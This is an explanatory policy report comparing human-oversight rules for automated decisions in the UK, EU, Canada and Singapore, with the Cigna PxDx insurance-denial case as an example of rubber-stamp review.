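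A manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others. The manager reviews the successful candidates but not the rejected ones, who most need someone to notice a mistake. The property manager who reads only the top five of 40 rental applications has the same problem. Under the ICO's approach, the software alone would have rejected the other 35 applicants, including the nurse.

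In the contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides on each one. This involvement is meaningful, but it takes a lot of work. The ICO's *Key findings* includes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At three minutes per application, the review would take one recruiter 13 weeks. The company would have bought the tool to avoid this work, and the ICO acknowledges the tension.

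Employers who did not think they were automating decisions had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO regards as a good basis to build on. They often gave candidates general privacy information or only referred them to a supplier's policy.

The employers in the study volunteered, so it was not an audit. The ICO did not examine outcomes or identify anyone the tools had harmed, and it did not report how many employers failed the test. Employers who expected trouble might have been less willing to talk, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

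The findings are still a useful check on surveys in which firms describe their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that used AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It also suggests that few firms report automated decisions because many systems keep some human involvement. But a manager who glances at red candidates could honestly tell a survey that the firm checks its outputs, so the 84% could include many organisations that only rubber-stamp them.

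### The loan reviewer against the five factors

The bank in the loan example could describe its process as human decision-making because the case reviewer approves every refusal before the letter goes out, but the process would not meet the ICO's test for meaningful human involvement.

| Factor | The bank's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reviews at a point where it matters | Sees the file before the letter goes out, but the review cannot stop the refusal |
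| Can influence the outcome | Can only refer the file to a team that never lends below the cut-off |
| Has authority to alter the decision | No |
| Has suitable training | Possibly, but has almost nothing to apply it to |
| Considers the relevant data | Sees a name, a score and the word "decline" |

The refusals are therefore solely automated. In the EU, the bank would need an exception and would probably argue that automation is necessary for entering into a loan contract. A regulator might question whether it is necessary, since banks assessed loans before they had the tool. If the supplier calculates the score itself and sends it to the bank, the supplier may also be making its own automated decision, as SCHUFA was.

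In the UK, the bank could keep refusing people automatically as long as it used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards. Those safeguards would help the nurse more than anything in Australian law. Slaughter and May point out that, under the draft guidance, she should receive enough information to "meaningfully understand the decision", including which parts of her case influenced it. She could then send her payslips and ask for a human to intervene.

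Article 22C of the UK GDPR does not define human intervention, so whether these rights help a loan applicant depends on who reviews her payslips. If the bank passed her request to the credit risk team, she would have exercised all her rights and still not have a loan.

The staff time each option takes will probably influence what the bank does. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 refusals a week would take nearly nine full-time staff. If the bank relied on the safeguards instead and 5% of the refused applicants objected, one person could spend 45 minutes on each objection and finish within the week. That would be a sensible use of staff if people who had been wrongly refused did object, but the low rate of review requests in Australian aged care gives some reason to doubt that they would.

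### When a weak reviewer removes a person's rights

One objection to this law is that an applicant could be better off with a fully automated refusal than with a poor human check. A person rejected by software alone has a right to an explanation and to human intervention. If the organisation adds a reviewer who does just enough to count as meaningful involvement, the person loses those specific rights and may gain very little in return. The rest of data protection law still applies, including the duties to be fair and accurate.

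The ICO says employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Adding a token reviewer does neither, so it should not change the applicant's rights.

This answer is good in principle, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result when it examined the substance of Uber's reviews. But it is harder for an individual to use. The nurse receives the same letter whether the reviewer studied her file for 20 minutes or clicked after two seconds, so she has no easy way of knowing that she has rights the bank has failed to honour. The bank may sincerely believe that she has none. The Uber drivers needed a union, lawyers and an appeal to establish that Uber's reviews were symbolic.

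Records would help if they showed more than a click, such as whether anyone had opened an applicant's documents. A regulator could then check this for the applicants with the lowest scores, as it would need to do with the red candidates.

A reviewer could also have every power on the ICO's list, read each file and still agree with the tool out of habit. Such a reviewer would probably pass the test, and applicants would lose the safeguards even though the review caught few mistakes. When organisations cannot tell whom a decision will significantly affect, the ICO advises them to apply the safeguards to everyone. A bank that is unsure how much its reviewers contribute could do the same, giving the nurse the reasons for its decision and a way to object whether or not a human had read her file.

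## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. The provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. Otherwise, a bank's case reviewer, for example, could do little to question a loan tool whose screen shows only a score. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must assign people who are able to oversee it.

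These duties cover only high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include credit scoring that denies people loans and software that sorts CVs or scores exams.

The bank cannot avoid the duties by having a person approve each refusal. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that a tool for ranking job applicants stays high-risk even if an HR manager approves the final hire. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Article 22 does not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement.

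### What the provider must build

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
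- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The loan tool's supplier might add a panel showing the main reasons for each score and tell banks to have an experienced lender recheck applicants with irregular pay. Halting the tool safely also takes some planning, because applicants would be no safer if stopping it left 300 applications unanswered or refused them all by default.

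Article 14 does not require a person to review every loan refusal. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a lender might argue that one employee monitoring the overall results is enough. That employee must be able to reverse an individual refusal, but this only helps an applicant if someone reviews their case.

### What the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover much of what a person needs to oversee decisions, but it does not specify how long they should have for each case. Still, it would be hard to describe a reviewer with two minutes and 17 seconds per file as properly supported. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the overseer's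 role must be a real job, and that paying for oversight at the start saves much more later.

The bank in the loan example would have trouble meeting the authority requirement, because its reviewer cannot reverse a refusal. It might instead name the head of credit risk, who has that authority, as its overseer. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so this could be acceptable if the head of credit risk sees enough of the refusals to notice errors.

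The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that employees who work with AI know enough about it. Since the 2026 amendments, they have only had to take measures to support employees in developing that knowledge. Article 26 sets a higher standard for overseers, who must have the necessary training.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. If a stadium's cameras match a spectator to a list of banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match before staff act on it.

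How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 30 out of 100 false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both would wrongly confirm about nine of the same matches. If a confidently worded message on the screen sways both in the same way, the figure could be close to 30. Article 14 requires separate checks, but it does not expressly require either person to compare the faces before seeing the system's result.

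The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check could matter most in these settings, because a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty. Article 26 separately prohibits police who use the technology on recorded footage from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

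### An assigned overseer but no registered executive

Neither article requires a bank to register a senior executive as accountable for its loan tool. The overseer can be quite junior, and the bank does not have to give a regulator a signed statement of their responsibilities. The Act therefore resembles a rule about case reviewers more than it resembles the Australian and UK regimes for financial executives.

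EU countries set penalties for "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", according to the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. A sole trader could meet that definition, but an employee who oversees a tool for a bank ordinarily would not. The fine for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. A bank with turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million, but the executive who bought the tool would not be fined under the Act.

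This protects junior overseers from taking the blame for a badly designed system. It also means the Act gives executives less personal reason to demand error reports than the PRA's fine on Carlos Abarca did, unless banking law or the bank's pay policy gives them one.

The EU expects more internal structure from companies whose general-purpose AI models could pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles having a system owner who has the means to do the job, but the code is voluntary and does not cover a bank that buys a credit tool.

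### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

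| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Private companies have no final deadline for bringing older systems into line with the high-risk rules. If a supplier lawfully puts its loan tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if one bank has the tool before that date, the supplier can keep selling identical copies to others in 2029.

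This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. A supplier might worry that adding a panel of reasons and an override function would count as a significant change and bring the whole tool under the Act. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count. The nurse could therefore wait well beyond 2027 for the Act to improve the system that refused her.

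### Guidelines and standards on oversight

The amended Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but these do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, deal only with which systems are high-risk. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text of the Act.

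A technical standard could be more useful to providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including human oversight. Once the Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the matching requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

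The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the end of public comment. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard contains requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, mainly those that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard may therefore help the loan tool's supplier more than the bank.

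ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, was also unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is meant for all types of organisation, so a bank might find it more relevant, but it offers only guidance.

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that deployers look to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for guidance. A bank that had kept evidence of meaningful human involvement would already have some of the records it needs under Article 26.

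### What a supplier and a bank would have to show

Suppose a supplier launches the loan tool in January 2028 and sells it to a bank in Madrid, so no exemption for older systems applies. The Act does not list the evidence needed for each part of oversight, but the following records would make a reasonable case.

| Part of oversight | Supplier's evidence | Bank's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding limits | Error rates for applicants with irregular pay, and a warning in the instructions | Overseers' results on sample files from such applicants |
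| Automation bias | Trials of the screen with lenders, using some wrong scores | The same kind of trial with its own staff and workload |
| Interpreting output | A screen that explains the score, with proof that lenders understand it | Reviewers' notes showing how they used the explanation |
| Overriding | A function that replaces a refusal before the letter goes out | Reversed refusals that led to loans |
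| Stopping | Test results showing that the tool halts without losing or refusing applications | A drill in which the overseer stopped the tool and lenders took over |
| Logs | Records that the tool creates automatically | Copies kept under banking rules |

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists more formal duties for the supplier: a conformity assessment before sale, an EU declaration of conformity, the CE mark found on many regulated products, and registration. The bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

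This division of duties can help an authority find out who was at fault. If the software has no function for reversing a refusal, the supplier probably designed it badly. If it has one and the bank has disabled it for reviewers, the bank has withheld the authority that Article 26 requires. But each company can also use the division as an excuse. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes deployers who treat oversight as the vendor's job, and recommends that deployers be able to show how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems.

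Suppose that in May 2028 the Madrid bank's complaints team notices that the tool has refused 40 nurses with good repayment records. Most nurses are women, so the bank may have reason to think that the tool discriminates. If using the tool as instructed may put people's fundamental rights at risk, Article 26 requires the bank to suspend it and to tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, so a committee that meets once a quarter would be too slow to handle the case.

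Banks can meet Article 26's routine monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplicate reports, but those rules may lead a bank to look harder for bad loans than for creditworthy applicants it rejected. This exception refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so a bank would probably still have to suspend a tool that threatened applicants' rights.

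### Can anyone measure automation bias?

Article 14 requires a design that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Critics can reasonably object that a reviewer who is aware of the bias could still approve a system's wrong refusals. The Act does not specify how to measure the bias or how much is acceptable, so a supplier might claim to have met the requirement by putting a warning on the screen.

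The IAPP article on oversight also reports a concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is unclear how a model reached its result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too broad to settle whether a particular reviewer can catch a particular tool's mistakes, but a company that relies on human oversight to make a system safe should have some evidence that its overseers notice errors.

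Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee "effectively", and companies can test this. For example, a bank could take 200 applications that its AI tool wrongly refused and divide them at random into two groups of 100. Reviewers would see the tool's refusal in only one group. If they approved 80 applications without seeing the refusal and 50 after seeing it, the 30-percentage-point difference would be a rough measure of automation bias. The 20 good applications they rejected without seeing the refusal would point to a different problem, such as poor training or missing documents.

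The test would also need files that the tool had rightly refused. Otherwise a reviewer who approved everyone would get a perfect score. The bank wants reviewers to reject the tool's mistakes while benefiting from it when it is right.

A standard could specify how to run this kind of test, how many files to use and what result is good enough. Setting that threshold would be hard, because missing three errors in 100 might be tolerable for small loans but not for asylum claims. A standard could at least require companies to report the result, so that buyers could compare tools.

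The bank could not rely on the supplier's result alone. Lenders who spend 20 minutes on each file in a trial may resist a wrong score that the bank's reviewer, who has 1,000 files a week, would accept. The bank would have to repeat the test under its own conditions. Article 26 requires competent overseers, but it does not expressly require a deployer to test whether they catch mistakes.

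## Canada and Singapore: human control graded by the stakes

The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canada's federal departments to score an automated system before they start using it. If the score is high enough, a person must make the final decision in every case. The directive comes from the secretariat of the Treasury Board of Canada, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments. Its requirements are firmer than those of the EU AI Act, which leaves a bank to work out how closely someone should examine each loan refusal.

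Singapore also matches human control to the stakes, but through guidance for firms, which choose for themselves where a person should step in.

### Who answers for a Canadian system

The directive gives nearly all its duties to one senior civil servant, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The deputy head, who runs the department, can name someone else instead. This person must complete the impact assessment, have the data and model tested for bias, monitor the results, train staff and ensure that people can intervene. These duties are much broader than those of a use case owner under the Australian government's AI policy.

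The directive's scope is also wider. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, and it expressly includes rules-based systems, so it would cover a Canadian version of Robodebt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so it also covers tools that only advise officers. A department can't avoid the directive by adding a reviewer, as an organisation sometimes can with Article 22 of the GDPR.

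The main gap is in older software. AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, which reproduces the 2023 text, exempts systems that a department built or bought before 1 April 2020.

Departments also have a stronger position with suppliers than the bank in the loan example. A department that uses proprietary software must keep a copy of every released version. The government must retain the right to test the system, or have outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case.

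### How the score sets the level

The assessment is a questionnaire about what the system does and whom it affects. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. The result also depends on how long the effects last, whether they are reversible and what data the system uses. The answers produce a percentage, which puts the system at one of four levels.

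| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Who can make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
| Who must approve the system | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
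| What staff receive | Nothing specific | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that they took them |

At levels III and IV, a person must also intervene at specific points during the process. An officer who sees only the final recommendation may have no way of noticing that the system misread a medical form at the start.

### A disability benefit that scores 58%

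Suppose the nurse from the loan example lives in Canada, injures her back and applies for a federal disability benefit. The department wants a tool that reads the medical forms and predicts whether an applicant qualifies. The tool scores 58% on the questionnaire, which puts it at level III.

Before launch, the assistant deputy minister must publish the assessment, have at least one qualified expert review the system, and publish the review or a plain summary of it. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The expert can come from another public body, a university, a campaign group or a contractor. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting affected groups where possible, which here would mean people with disabilities. The deputy head must then approve the tool, and the staff who work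 with it must take courses.

When the nurse applies, the department must tell her that it uses an automated system. If the tool predicts that she doesn't qualify, an officer has to make the decision. If the officer refuses her, the department must send her a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made, along with her options for challenging it. The directive doesn't create a new appeal, so she has only the options that already exist for that benefit.

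The same department might have tools at other levels. A tool that decides whether she gets two more weeks to send a missing form might be level I, and the department would only have to publish a general explanation of common results. A tool that awards a small, temporary allowance might be level II. A system that assesses whether a refugee would be in danger if sent home might be level IV, because a mistake could be fatal.

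Oddly, the department's safeguards could reduce the human control required in the nurse's case. A second set of questions covers safeguards such as consultation and data quality. If the department scores at least 80% on these questions, it can deduct 15% from the impact score. That would lower the score from 58 to about 49, which is level II. Software could then refuse her without an officer making the decision, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the tool.

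The deduction gives departments a reason to test and consult properly. But good data safeguards don't make a wrong refusal less serious for the nurse, and they may be a poor substitute for someone who can ask her doctor a question. It would be more sensible to let safeguards reduce the paperwork but keep the rule on human decisions tied to the original score.

Departments also score themselves, so a manager whose project scores 52% has a motive to change a few answers to lower the result. Publishing the assessment is a partial check, since a patients' group could read it and dispute the claim that a refusal is easy to reverse.

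### What is known about compliance

No public, independent audit appears to measure how well departments comply. An outsider can spot a system with no published assessment only if they know the system exists. Even a published assessment can't show whether officers at level III ever disagree with the tool.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed explanations, peer review, contingency planning and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges and risks. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the assistant deputy minister sign a compliance report and that the centre of government monitor compliance. This suggests that the Secretariat did not yet have a clear picture of what departments were doing.

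The latest amendments date from 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that they followed the fourth review and drew on advice from experts inside and outside the federal government. The signed report was a 2024 proposal and may not have become a requirement. Requiring it would be useful, because an official who has to sign is more likely to ask for the figures first.

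If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The government's compliance framework sets out consequences for individuals as well as institutions. These consequences go further than anything in the Australian AI policy, but they will have little effect if nobody checks whether departments comply.

### What Guideline E-23 asks of model owners

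The directive does not apply to private banks, so it would not help the nurse with her loan. Canadian banks will instead have to follow *Guideline E-23* on model risk management from 1 May 2027. The guideline comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness.

The guideline covers every kind of model, from old actuarial formulas to neural networks, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* stresses that the guideline does not ban any technique. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, but OSFI excluded pension plans. Each institution must keep an inventory of models whose risk is more than negligible and manage each model from design to retirement, with closer control of riskier models.

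Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, every model has an owner who coordinates the work on it, but the owner can be a unit rather than an individual. A bank could list "Retail Credit Analytics", a team of 15 people, as the owner of its loan tool, and a supervisor looking into the tool's refusals would not know which of them was accountable. An inventory that allows this is useful for finding models but provides only weak named accountability.

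According to Mondaq's *Model risk management for federally regulated financial institutions*, OSFI expects senior managers and everyone with a role in a model, including its owner, developer, reviewer and approver, to understand its intended use, its limitations and the harm it could do to the business. The reviewer checks the model, not individual applicants. Like APRA, OSFI is mainly concerned with harm to the business, so the guideline may do little for a nurse who is wrongly refused.

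### What Singapore's central bank expects of boards

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

Boards and senior managers must provide effective oversight "with clear accountabilities", as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. That includes deciding how much AI risk the firm will accept and setting policies to stay within that limit. In the consultation draft, MAS also asked them to define roles, set up a way to escalate problems and have the capacity to oversee AI, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).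 In separate guidelines, MAS already asks firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions, so a bank could make one of those managers accountable for its loan tool.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for AI in the services they deliver, even when another company developed or operates it.

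The expectations arrive in two stages, which Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* sets out.

| Date | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight by the board and senior managers, and systems for managing AI risk |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls over each stage of an AI system's life, and the skills and capacity to use AI |

Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the consultation announcement, in which the proposals on controls and capacity are separate from those on board oversight. Putting oversight first is understandable, since a board has to know which systems the firm uses before it can decide how to control them. But for a year a bank could have a clearly accountable executive while its reviewers still lack the training or information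 to catch a bad refusal.

In March 2026 MAS published a handbook and case studies to give firms practical help, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies. The guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS can consider any departure when it judges how risky a firm is.

### Approval checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore gives more detailed advice on human approval in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is for organisations of every kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched the framework in January 2026. The timing of human approval matters because an AI agent can send emails or make payments before anyone reviews its work.

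One of the framework's four parts is about making humans "meaningfully accountable". MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's launch statement, puts the weight on "significant checkpoints" at which the agent must stop until a person approves. These fall into four broad kinds. In a bank they might be:

- a high-stakes action, such as refusing a loan;
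- an irreversible action, such as sending a customer's payslips to another company;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening the files of people who have not applied for anything;
- a limit that the user has set, such as any payment above $500.

Organisations should also decide who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside companies such as model developers. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes advice to tie agents to a human user or department that authorises their actions. Allowing a department to fill this role creates the same difficulty as OSFI's definition of a model owner.

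Adding checkpoints does not always give people more control. Suppose a bank has one employee approve 400 of an AI agent's actions a day. At a minute each, that takes six hours and 40 minutes, and by midday the employee will probably be approving actions without reading them. If the bank requires approval only for the 20 actions that could seriously hurt someone, the employee can spend 20 minutes on each.

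Mondaq's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* reports that approval requests should be "contextual and digestible". A request that reads "Refuse this loan because income fell by 40% in June?" gives the employee a reason they can question, which "Approve step 14?" does not. But if the agent writes the summary, it may leave out the employer's letter explaining that the nurse was on unpaid leave in June, so the employee also needs access to the file and enough time to read it.

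People who start out reviewing an AI's actions carefully can end up approving them out of habit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records the advice to audit human oversight regularly for effectiveness. This is a better instruction than most regulators give, because it accounts for human checks becoming less effective over time. If the median time to approve an action dropped from 90 seconds in January to four seconds in June, an auditor should ask why. The employee may have become quicker with experience, which the auditor could check by planting known errors, as with the loan reviewer.

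The Mills Review found the British accountability regime harder to apply to people who approve or only observe an AI's work, and Singapore is still working on this problem too. In October 2026 its government told Parliament that existing guidelines apply to AI agents and that it was reviewing the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether financial firms need more guidance on agents.

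MAS is also preparing for AI agents that act for customers. Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, describes a planned protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. If the nurse's agent applied for a loan, the bank would need to know that the agent was hers, and whether she had allowed it to accept an interest rate of 14% or only to ask for quotes. Without a record of this, it would be hard to establish afterwards who had agreed to the loan.

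### A rule for departments and advice for firms

The Canadian directive is binding, and a department can't decide that a level III system handles too many cases for humans to make the decisions. A firm in Singapore can conclude that loan refusals are routine and let an agent send them without breaching IMDA's framework, which isn't binding anyway. The Canadian rule is clearly safer for someone who is refused.

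It would be difficult to impose on every company, though. Canada applies it to one employer, which can write the questionnaire, train the staff and pay for the officers. A fixed score for all firms would also face the objection raised in the UK against detailed rules, that small and large firms need different checks. MAS could still set minimum requirements for a few familiar decisions, such as refusing credit or closing an account, without setting rules for the rest.

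Canada's rule is weaker on how the person reviews each file. An officer at level III must be trained and make the final decision, but the directive sets no minimum review time and does not require departments to test whether officers catch the tool's mistakes. The officer handling the nurse's benefit claim could agree with the tool 1,000 times in a row and comply with the rule each time. The assistant deputy minister already has to monitor the system's results on a schedule and could audit the officers at the same time, as IMDA advises.

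## US health insurance denials and California's test of human involvement

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, appear to have approved its software's refusals almost automatically. A rule like Canada's would not prevent this. American insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they don't consider "medically necessary", but many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, to review the claim first. The refusal letter carries the doctor's name, so the patient knows who officially made the decision.

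### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna's review system using internal documents and interviews with former employees. ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* in March 2023.

The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. If a claim for a listed test or treatment gave any other diagnosis, the software flagged it for denial. Medical directors then signed the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

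Before PxDx, a nurse would screen a claim and a medical director would review it. This could cost a few hundred dollars for each denial, so it was often cheaper to pay for a minor test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna predicted "a negative customer experience" in a company presentation, but added the test.

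Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, signed the letter. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Knowing from the start which doctor had denied his claim had not helped van Terheyden get it paid.

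### What a doctor can review in 1.2 seconds

The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full time for the two months.

The doctors may have looked closely at a few claims, but 100 hours is only enough for 3,000 reviews of two minutes each. That would cover 1% of the claims and leave no time for the other 297,000. The reviewer in the loan example has two minutes and 17 seconds per file, more than 100 times Cigna's average.

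Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the documents also counted denials by doctor. A company scorecard showed that Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 hours a week and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim. Even if she had worked 12 hours every day, she would have had only 21 seconds. Dopke did not respond to the reporters, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these numbers.

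Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and 285,000 would stand whether or not they were right. ProPublica later reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, had written to Cigna about figures in which about 80% of certain denials were overturned. Those figures covered requests for approval before treatment, so they don't measure how many PxDx denials were wrong.

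### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company said its doctors did review claims, if quickly, checking the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna had also said that only "a small subset of services" went through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

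There is a reasonable case for automating some denials. If nothing on a claim could justify the test, a doctor may add little by studying it for five minutes. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and that everyone gains when health care costs less. But his argument does not justify promising patients a medical director's decision without giving the director time to make it. An insurer that agrees with Muney could instead tell patients that software found a mismatch, and invite their doctors to correct the code or send the records.

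### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients also relied on a California statute that reserves such denials to licensed clinicians. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

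At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that the doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no legal claims left, because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx was not used on their insurance claims and they had nothing to contradict it.

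In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

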